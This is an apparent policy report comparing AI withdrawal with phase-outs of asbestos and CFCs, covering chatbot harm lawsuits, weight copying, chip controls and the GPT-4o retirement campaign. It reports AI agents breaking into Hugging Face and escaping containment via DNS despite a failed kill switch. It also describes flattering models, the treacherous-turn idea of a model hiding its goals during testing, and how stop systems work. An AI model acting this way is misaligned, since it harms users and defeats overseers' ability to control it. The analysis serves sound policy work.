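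The most suggestive result is that most of the 86 reports that dated the start of the harm placed it between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over between conversations. But the support group began collecting reports in August 2025, and people tend to report recent events. That alone could have produced much of the cluster. Morrin and colleagues say that their study can neither establish a cause nor estimate how common the problem is.

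*The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of how psychiatric patients use language models, also points out that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis, and that existing studies suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis without proving that they do. Unlike mesothelioma, psychosis is fairly common and has many causes, including drugs and lack of sleep, so a case in a heavy chatbot user is not strong evidence that the chatbot caused it.

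A large number of suicides caused by chatbots could go unproved. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, some 80,000 of 900 million chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have talked to a chatbot about it. If chatbots raised the risk by a factor of 1.3, a figure invented for this example, about 24,000 more people would die each year. That would be a disaster, but it would add only about 3% to the world's total, which could easily pass for normal variation. From the statistics alone, the family of a user who died could put the chance that the chatbot was the cause at only 23%.

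If researchers proved such a harm, it would mainly support a limited withdrawal. Developers could replace a flattering model with a less flattering one, and a government could ban companion chatbots for children without touching other uses. Perlis and colleagues found the link with depression only for personal use of AI, not for use at work or school, so their results don't support removing AI from offices.

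### Lawsuits and chat logs

Families have sued without waiting for better studies. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls it the first case of its kind against the company. It also reports that the judge in an earlier case against the chatbot company Character.AI let most of the claims proceed and rejected a free-speech defence. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI about a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

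By December 2026 one San Francisco judge was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, as Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. Most of them allege negligence, wrongful death and a defective product. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter law on products. Even if the families win that point, they still have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that causation will decide the negligence and wrongful-death claims, and that the outcome will depend heavily on the facts of each case. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which can relieve others of liability, though there are exceptions.

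Eight US states avoided part of the problem of tracing harm to its cause when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They sued separately but with the same lawyers, as Florida had done in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims that OpenAI's products were safe. A state that sues over a misleading claim generally doesn't have to prove that the product caused any particular death.

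A chatbot conversation can survive word for word, which gives the families evidence that asbestos victims never had, since nobody can recover a record of the fibres a worker breathed in 1950. According to the Raine court papers, Adam's chats contain almost 1,300 mentions of suicide, and he was using the chatbot for nearly four hours a day in the period before his death. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death when he spoke of suicide. They could count 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions.

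OpenAI relies on the same kind of record. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. Both sides may be quoting the logs accurately. The logs can show what ChatGPT wrote and when, but not what Adam would have done without it.

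Doctors run into the same difficulty. *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman whose chatbot reassured her in those words while she was developing delusions. She had also been taking prescription stimulants and sleeping badly. Her delusions went away after treatment in hospital, then returned three months later. When doctors suspect a drug, they learn a lot from whether symptoms stop when the patient gives it up and return when the patient resumes it. But this woman had stopped her antipsychotic medicine, restarted the stimulants and kept using chatbots heavily, so her relapse does not show which of these was responsible. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) had extracts from their patient's chats that showed the chatbot contradicting medical advice, but they still attributed his illness mainly to drugs.

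Researchers could learn more by combining many chat logs with medical histories. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to do this with mentally ill patients, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. A developer could also feed a recorded conversation to another model to see whether it would have answered more safely, an experiment that has no equivalent for asbestos. The result would help a court decide whether a safer design was possible. The developer could repeat the experiment with the original model only by keeping a copy after withdrawing it.

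### How long proof took for chemicals

Comparing the current evidence on chatbots with the finished case against asbestos would be unfair. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, warned about asbestos dust in 1898. Doctors named the lung disease asbestosis in 1927, but they did not firmly establish the link with cancer until the 1960s. ChatGPT has been available for only four years. Researchers may get an answer about chatbots sooner, though, because some of ChatGPT's suspected harms appear within months, whereas asbestos cancers usually take decades.

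Proof of harm did not lead to a quick ban on asbestos either. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to phase out most asbestos products in 1989, but manufacturers had the rule overturned in court. The agency did not ban the remaining uses until 2024, sixty years after Selikoff's study. But governments agreed to the first cuts in CFCs before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole. How much proof a government demands depends partly on what it would have to give up, and withdrawing general-purpose AI would mean giving up a great deal.

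### A misaligned system might give no warning

These methods all depend on counting victims. They may not work for a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that such a system might behave well while it was weak, because people would correct it or shut it down if it misbehaved. It would act on its real goals only once nobody could stop it. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn.

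If Bostrom is right, a good safety record is very weak evidence that an AI system is safe. If a safe system and a dangerous one were both certain to pass a test, a pass would not change the odds that the system is dangerous. There would also be no dose-response relationship to detect. Asbestos harmed the most heavily exposed workers first, and their illness could serve as a warning to everyone else. A misaligned system might do no visible harm for years and then do an enormous amount, in which case the proof would come too late for a phase-out.

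A catastrophe could also happen without any deception. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control. It also notes that small failures in a complex, tightly connected system can combine into a disaster that none of them would have caused alone. Investigators might have recorded each failure without foreseeing the disaster.

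The main reply is that a system is unlikely to become good at deception all at once. Less capable systems with the same tendencies would get caught first, giving people time to respond. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits this pattern. It was serious but not catastrophic, and the eight states were citing it in court three months later.

Developers can also test a model before release by staging situations where it could misbehave and watching what it does. A clean result is stronger evidence when there are more tests. If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. For a model that answers a billion requests a day, this still allows up to 300,000 failures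 a day. That might be acceptable for wrong translations, but not for attempts to escape control. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which would be false in the case of a treacherous turn.

Warnings are useful only if people recognise them, as the overlooked satellite readings of the ozone hole showed. Even when they do, AI developers can train a model to stop doing whatever alarmed them. This may remove the dangerous tendency or only teach the model to hide it, and later tests could look equally clean in both cases.

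The American ban on most CFC aerosols in 1978 is a precedent for acting on a theory before anyone has observed the harm. But scientists understood the chemistry well enough to estimate the eventual loss of ozone and then check their predictions against the atmosphere. Nobody can yet calculate the danger from a misaligned AI system in a comparable way. Smaller incidents and tests will probably give some warning, but that warning may not be clear enough to persuade a government to withdraw general-purpose AI, especially if each incident seems to have a cheaper remedy.

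## Copies, hardware and control of supply

A government that decides to withdraw a product has to stop people from getting it. For a chemical, it can do this mostly by closing the factories, because the amount already in use then shrinks on its own. Copies of an AI model don't disappear this way, so a government would have to control something other than production.

### How a chemical stock runs down

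Let P be the amount of a chemical that factories add to the stock in a year, and d the fraction of the stock that leaks away, breaks down or goes to an incinerator. Then

next year's stock = (1 − d) × this year's stock + P

If production stops and d is 5%, about 36% of the stock (0.95<sup>20</sup>) remains after 20 years. The harm shrinks with the stock. A stock of 100 tonnes that leaks 5% a year releases 5 tonnes in the first year and 1.8 tonnes in the twenty-first. Governments can also raise d by collecting and destroying old chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the Multilateral Fund is paying for 127 developing countries to inventory their used or unwanted stocks and plan their disposal.

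CFC-11 that leaks from equipment forms a second stock in the air, which natural processes remove without anyone's cooperation. They remove about 2% of it each year, according to the Associated Press (2018), so two-thirds would remain after 20 years even if all emissions stopped.

### How scientists found illegal CFC-11

The same equation can reveal cheating. Scientists who know d and measure the air in two successive years can work out how much gas people released in between:

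emissions = next year's stock − (1 − d) × this year's stock

The Montreal Protocol has banned nearly all CFC production worldwide since 2010, so emissions of CFC-11 should have kept falling as old equipment wore out. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that emissions had risen instead. The amount of CFC-11 in the air kept falling, but more slowly than before. According to EFCTC, a European industry body, the paper estimated the unexpected emissions at 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year.

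EFCTC argued that this added only about 1% to the chlorine in the stratosphere and would not significantly affect the recovery of the ozone layer even if it continued. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Maryland, told the Associated Press that the recovery would be threatened if it continued. Much depends on how long it continues. With d at 2%, emissions of 13,000 tonnes every year would eventually keep an extra 650,000 tonnes in the air (13,000 divided by 0.02), but it would take many decades to get close to that.

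Later studies traced about 60% of the increase to eastern China, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. Air from the same region contained more CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride, which can escape during CFC-11 production. This suggested that at least some of the gas was newly made there rather than leaked from old foam or refrigerators. The producers had kept their output out of official reports, but the gas was still detectable in the air.

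### Why deleting most copies is not enough

Model weights don't wear out. A disk may fail, but its owner can copy the file to a new one first, and the copy is as good as the original. Copying even a large model can take only a few hours. The investor Tunguz gives the size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, as 2.8 trillion parameters, which are the numbers in the weights file. If each takes up half a byte, the file is 1.4 terabytes and takes just over three hours to send over a connection that carries a gigabit per second.

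If 1,000 people have a copy of a banned model and officials have a 99% chance of finding and deleting each one, they should expect to miss ten. The chance that they find all 1,000 is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about one in 23,000, and any copy they miss can replace the rest within a day. Deleting 99% of the copies may therefore prevent almost none of the damage, unless the remaining owners keep the file to themselves, whereas destroying 99% of a stock of CFCs prevents 99% of the damage it would have done.

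A stored copy also gives off nothing that an inspector could measure from outside. Police can act on a tip or search a suspect's computers. That may work when a handful of employees have had access to the file, but not when thousands of strangers have downloaded it.

A stored model goes out of date, and few businesses would break the law to use a five-year-old model if they could legally use a better one. But an outdated model isn't necessarily harmless. Correct instructions for growing a dangerous virus would be just as useful to a terrorist in ten years. Skill at breaking into computers should lose value as software companies fix the weaknesses a model can exploit, although the fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, to build working attacks on six releases.

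### Abilities that survive in other models

A developer without a copy of a model's weights can also preserve much of its ability through distillation. The developer sends the model many questions, saves the answers, and trains a second model to give similar ones. The second model usually learns the skills less completely, but it keeps working if a government later deletes every copy of the original, and the saved answers can be used to train more models. CFCs had no equivalent, because replacing CFC-12 with HFC-134a does not make HFC-134a any more like CFC-12.

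An order to withdraw a named model would not cover models trained on its answers, a practice called distillation. If the order were widened to include them, officials would have to prove where a model's training data came from, which is difficult even for the companies involved. American developers accuse Chinese ones of relying on distillation. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports that Moonshot replied that Kimi K3's gains came from an original design and that the model was not a distilled copy of an existing one. The commentary adds that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, improved again even after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation.

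Neither point settles the matter, because a company can invent a new design and still train it partly on a rival's answers, and it can keep using answers it collected before the defences went up. 佘 also argues that distillation can help a developer catch up but not take the lead. That may be true, but a developer that wanted to preserve a withdrawn model's abilities would only need to catch up.

### Computing power as the point of control

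The main counterargument is that a file of weights is useless without computers to run it. Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips have 141 gigabytes of memory each, so holding Kimi K3 takes at least ten of them, and in practice probably two servers with eight chips each. Those sixteen chips could serve an office, but a company serving hundreds of millions of people needs enormous data centres, and it can't easily hide the buildings, cooling equipment or power lines.

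The chips also come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest layers. The supply of CFCs was less concentrated, with eighteen companies making most of the world's total.

Chips wear out too, so the stock equation applies to them. If 20% of the world's AI chips failed each year (an invented figure) and nobody made more, about 11% would be left after ten years. A government that cannot find the copies of a model could therefore still limit how many people can use it.

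Whether closing the big data centres would be enough depends on the harm. It would nearly eliminate harms that come from very wide use, such as chatbots flattering millions of unhappy people. But if one person with sixteen chips can use a model to attack a power grid, the worst danger would remain.

Limits on computing power also can't target a particular model or use. The same sixteen chips can run Kimi K3 or a permitted model of the same size, and can run either one for permitted or forbidden uses. A government that wanted to remove one model or one kind of use would have to monitor how every owner used its chips. It could withdraw general-purpose AI just by reducing the number of chips, so limits on computing power best suit the most ambitious level of withdrawal.

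### How falling hardware needs weaken this control

The number of chips needed for a given ability keeps falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved roughly every eight months since 2012. The computation needed to run a model of the same ability has also fallen sharply, because developers have learned to make smaller models that perform as well.

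Suppose 20% of chips fail each year, while the number needed to run a model of a given ability halves each year. The remaining chips can then run 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 times as many such models as the year before. This capacity falls only if the halving takes longer than about 3.1 years, which is how long half the chips take to fail at that rate. If efficiency kept improving at the pace of recent years, a ban on making new chips would reduce the number of chips, but the capacity to run dangerous models would keep growing.

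That calculation probably overstates the problem, because the improvements come from research, much of which consists of training new models. A ban on training above some level would slow that research. The savings on an existing model are also limited. Llama 2 70B, released by Meta in 2023, was the first open model to approach the frontier, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*. Its 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Rounding them to half a byte each reduces this to 35 gigabytes, which fits on a well-equipped desktop computer, but rounding them much further spoils the answers.

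Kimi K3 has forty times as many parameters as Llama 2 70B, so the most capable models have become harder to run in secret. A model as capable as Llama 2, however, is now easy to run almost anywhere. Limiting computing power could restrict the newest and most dangerous models for some years, but its effect would weaken unless governments also stopped people from developing smaller models with the same abilities.

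### Hosted models and OpenAI's pauses

Most people use AI through hosted models, which run on computers the provider owns or rents. The provider can switch off a hosted model for everyone at once, without having to find the users. OpenAI stopped models on its own research computers twice in 2026.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet in July, after discovering that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. The company estimated that its new monitoring needed about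 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

The second pause followed another escape on 20 September. Jeremy Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) describes how an agent that was supposed to be cut off from the internet sent questions to a public chatbot. The agent used a DNS resolver, the service that looks up a website's numerical address. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration error, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models while it closed the security gap. By 23 October it had resumed frontier training with stronger defences, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

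OpenAI has since announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), each job has to get permission every time it asks a model for more output. Once staff or a monitoring program have marked the job as stopped, the system refuses the next request. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, it refuses every request until it is working again. 凤凰网 adds that OpenAI's customer services are more centralised than its research and that the company can already take them offline.

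These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop a hosted model quickly, as long as the controls work. They are limited evidence about withdrawal, because OpenAI chose to pause, continued to serve its customers, and kept the weights so that it could resume. A provider may also have installed copies on a customer's own network, as the US Defense Department requires for classified work, and a central switch might not disable those copies.

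### Open-weight models in late 2026

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, because anyone may download its weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most capable such model so far. When it launched on 23 October 2026, it was available only through a paid service, and Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Until it released them on 4 November, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model by turning off the service. After that, the only remaining controls were on the people and computers that ran the model.

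Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to the best hosted models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points at launch, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another of the firm's indexes to measure how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to the release of the open-weight model's weights.

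| Open-weight model | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average delay at four months for early 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found the best open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to the models' abilities.

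The delay limits how long a government has to act. If a new hosted model turned out to be dangerous, an open-weight model with the same ability might normally be expected six months later. In that time, the government would have to discover the danger, agree on a response and persuade every developer near the frontier, including those in other countries, not to publish its weights. The US Defense Department took more than seven months just to remove one company's models from its own systems. The government may have a little more time than six months, because Raschka measures the delay only from a closed model's public release, and the developer may have known what the model could do for months before that.

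Developers often train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this is weak protection for an open-weight model because, as Semafor points out, users can remove the guardrails. Many organisations rent open-weight models from hosting companies instead of running them themselves, and a government could order those companies to stop offering them. That would end most ordinary business use but leave the downloaded copies.

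### The American chip rules

The United States already controls the supply of AI chips, though its purpose is to slow down China. It has tightened the rules repeatedly since October 2022, with some reversals. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, made it easier to sell China the H200 chip. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. In May BIS confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences too, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

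That still let Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. A new rule took effect on 19 November to stop them from getting round the export limits this way (BIS, 2026). Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres that already provide such computing power have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, because BIS fears buyers there will pass them on.

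The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Running at 40% of their top speed, 760 of these chips could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the MAGIC proposal's limit for training, in a little under 40 days. They could also run 47 copies of Kimi K3, at sixteen chips per copy.

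The rule adds together the chips in data centres that are linked and work as a unit. This should restrict training, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly. It restricts running an existing model much less, because each copy works independently. A company could rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold in all of them.

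The same rule abolished the export classification for model weights. The Biden administration had introduced it in January 2025 as part of a wider set of controls, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce them. American policy has therefore moved from controlling copies towards controlling computers, although nobody designed it as preparation for withdrawing AI. The policy also leaves American companies free to use as many chips as they can buy, whereas the Montreal Protocol worked partly because the countries that restricted trade in CFCs were also giving them up.

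### Checking that countries keep to a limit

Countries that agreed to limit computing power would need a way to detect violations, and they could not do so by measuring the atmosphere, as the ozone treaty's members could. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods. Some, such as satellite imagery and monitoring of energy use, need no cooperation from the suspected country. Others require inspections of data centres or chip factories, or chips that report their location and activity.

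A chip's location is relatively easy to check. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if a chip answers a secure message within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Checking what a chip is computing is harder. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that each chip should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it is working on. The developer would record its training, and inspectors would check whether snapshots from a sample of chips matched that record.

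Checking a random sample of chips works well against large training runs. If a secret run occupies 10% of a country's chips, inspectors who check 44 at random have a 99% chance of finding at least one of the chips involved. But if someone is secretly running a banned model on 0.1% of the chips, inspectors have to check about 4,600 for the same chance. Both figures assume that the country has declared all its chips, so inspectors would also have to account for every chip from the factory onwards.

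Chips sold without such features would remain a problem for years. If every new chip kept a log from tomorrow and 20% of older chips failed each year, about a third of the older chips would still work after five years.

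## Users, companies and governments that oppose withdrawal

Hazardous products often stay in use for decades after their dangers are known, because the people who benefit from them resist giving them up. *Time to Break the “Lock-In” Impediments to Chemicals Management* (2022) attributes this to lock-in, a term from climate policy for economic, technical, social and political ties that reinforce one another, so that no single user or company can easily give up the product. The think tank IISD describes the same problem in farming, where early choices and economies of scale hold back alternatives to pesticides.

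The lock-in paper's three cases are the weedkiller paraquat, asbestos and PFOS, a PFAS chemical. About 70 countries have banned paraquat, but it remains legal in the United States, Australia and many poorer countries. According to Chemistry World's *Should the EU stop exports of pesticides it has banned?*, many of these buy it from countries that forbid its use at home. The lock-in paper criticises regulators for looking at only part of the problem, such as demand but not supply. Countries that ban paraquat but still export it are making this mistake. A government would repeat it if it stopped its own citizens from using an AI model but let the developer keep selling access abroad.

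Asbestos shows how an industry's political ties can hinder controls on its product. When Vladimir Putin was prime minister, the Center for Public Integrity reported that Russia's asbestos industry employed 400,000 people and, together with Kazakhstan's, earned at least $800 million a year. *Russia helps block export restriction on asbestos* (Larson, 2015) reported that Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Zimbabwe stopped a UN meeting in 2015 from adding white asbestos to the list of substances under the Rotterdam Convention. The listing would only have required exporters to ensure that the importing country knew the risks, without banning the trade.

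The ties to PFAS are more technical, because manufacturers use them in so many products. *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats* lists this widespread use among four reasons for slow action, along with the authorities' long reliance on voluntary measures. The largest current and former PFAS makers spent about $55.7 million between 2019 and 2022 on lobbying over PFAS and other chemical rules, according to *Complementing global chemicals management through shaping consumer behavior*.

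People also resist chemical phase-outs, but their resistance to withdrawing AI may be stronger. The asbestos industry won protection from its governments even though it earned in a year only about what Anthropic now takes in over four days. But it employed far more people than the leading AI developers do, many of them in towns with little other work, and politicians may care more about those jobs than about the revenue.

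### What the AI companies would lose

CFCs made up a few per cent of DuPont's sales, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell almost nothing but AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*), and Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). The CFC market of 1988 was worth $2.7 billion, or between $7 billion and $8 billion at today's prices. The two companies' combined annualised revenue of about $131 billion is roughly 17 times as much.

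Annualised figures project recent sales over a full year, so they make a company whose growth is about to stall look stronger than it is. In *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) reports that Anthropic's actual third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. That would be $67 billion over a year, and using this number instead would barely change the comparison with CFCs.

Investors have bet on much more than current sales. Anthropic's share offering in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI's shares have no public market price. The company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, and Landymore cites a report that it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. A company that needs outside money can't easily tell investors that it may have to withdraw its only product.

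Anthropic has also promised to spend $900.9 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing capacity. That is eleven years of revenue at the October rate, and about half falls due by the end of 2030. DuPont had idle CFC plants in the 1980s, which made it easier to leave the business. Anthropic, by contrast, has committed to pay for capacity it needs only if its AI business keeps growing. The companies that expect those payments would also have reason to oppose a withdrawal. So would Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, which both have billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic, according to Omor Ibne Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*.

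Google looks more like DuPont, since it earned large profits from advertising before it had a chatbot. But it has built AI into its search engine and advertising, so withdrawing general-purpose AI would disrupt those businesses too.

Anthropic's legal structure gives it some freedom to put safety before profit. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Such a board could lawfully accept losses that an ordinary company's directors would fight. But no one has yet asked it to give up the company's main product, and other developers have different owners and rules.

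All this concerns the withdrawal of general-purpose AI, since a developer that loses one model or one kind of use still has a business.

### Who would gain from a withdrawal

DuPont became an ally of the CFC ban because it had substitutes that would not sell while CFCs were legal. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) adds that industry opposition faded once companies saw that controls were inevitable. At that point, lobbying was probably a waste of money that companies could instead spend on alternatives to win a share of the new market.

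Withdrawing one AI model likewise creates allies among the rival developers that could replace it. OpenAI had a deal with the US Defense Department within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. A ban on one use of AI also has natural supporters among the people who would do that work instead. The Writers Guild of America, for example, won limits on the use of AI in film and television scripts in 2023 after striking for almost five months.

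DuPont was unusual in having both the most power to block the ban and a chance to profit from it. It is harder to find a comparable company for the withdrawal of general-purpose AI. Makers of narrower software would gain customers, but none has the influence of a frontier developer. The biggest winners might be workers whose jobs AI threatens. There are many of them, but each has a small or uncertain stake, they work in unrelated trades, and many use AI every day.

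### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's attempt to retire GPT-4o shows how users can resist the withdrawal of even a single model. The company launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. In an online question session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, many users complained that the new model was worse. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and Altman said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding how long to keep it.

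Another dispute began in late September, when users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes answered emotional messages with a different model from the one they had selected. OpenAI confirmed that it did this for safety. Families had already begun to sue the company over GPT-4o, and seven more lawsuits followed in November.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said that newer models now had the warmth and creativity that users had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not cite any danger. OpenAI removed the model on 13 February, although business and education customers could use it inside customised chatbots until 3 April, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Other companies could still build GPT-4o into their own products. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January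 14* (2026), a web-design site's guide for customers, gives 14 January 2027 as the end date for that access.

Keep4o, the campaign to save GPT-4o, has continued since OpenAI withdrew the model. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported 23,930 signatures on the campaign's main petition by 11 October. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's offices in February, with several hundred paper cranes. Campaigners first asked OpenAI to bring the model back, then to publish its weights. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked the company at least to promise not to delete the weights. OpenAI has not answered.

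The estimate that 0.1% of users were still using GPT-4o probably understates how many people wanted it. According to one petition, free users could not select the model, and ChatGPT kept switching other users to GPT-5, so they had to change it back. But 0.1% of 900 million weekly users would be 900,000 people, and the petition has fewer than 24,000 signatures. Most of those still using GPT-4o seem to have accepted its withdrawal or complained in private.

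### Why users objected

Two studies have examined what the campaigners wrote on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from the nine days around GPT-4o's first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user, who called the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

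Lai also found that, of the 31 posts that described the loss of choice with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made demands about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that barely mentioned choice or didn't mention it at all. The first group is very small, and calling a removal "forced" is already close to complaining about rights, so this only weakly suggests that the manner of the removal made people angrier.

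In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Yiwen Wu (2026) followed the campaign to keep GPT-4o for eight months, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages and sorted them with GPT-4o mini. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 29% mentioned users' rights and 28% mentioned the lack of an equal alternative. Hardly any posts were mainly about which model to use instead.

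Both researchers searched for the campaign's hashtag, so their results explain why campaigners objected but not how common such objections are. The posts in Wu's study came from only 6,270 accounts, and those in Lai's from 381.

The campaign against removing the model succeeded in August 2025 but failed in February 2026. By then OpenAI had improved the successor, most users had switched to it, and the company gave notice before the removal. These are the usual advantages of a phase-out over a sudden ban, though OpenAI may also have been more determined to remove the model after so many lawsuits over it.

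Some users oppose a model's retirement because they think its replacement is worse, not only because they are fond of it. In November 2026 OpenAI set a date for retiring GPT-5.6, and the model's fans protested that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). They may have been right, since Landymore's sources blame OpenAI's flat revenue largely on the new model's disappointing launch.

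### Whether attachment has a chemical parallel

Most people who owned a refrigerator that used CFC-12 did not know what was in it, and they were satisfied if the next one kept food cold. Alcohol, which the United States banned in 1920 and legalised again in 1933, is a closer chemical parallel to AI because drinkers liked the product itself and many broke the law to get it. But they would usually accept another brand, whereas some of GPT-4o's users wanted only that model.

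A single model is technically the easiest thing to withdraw, but someone who regards it as a friend is attached to that particular model and would not see a more capable one as a substitute. The military staff who delayed replacing Claude, by contrast, preferred it for practical reasons, so a good enough rival could eventually satisfy them.

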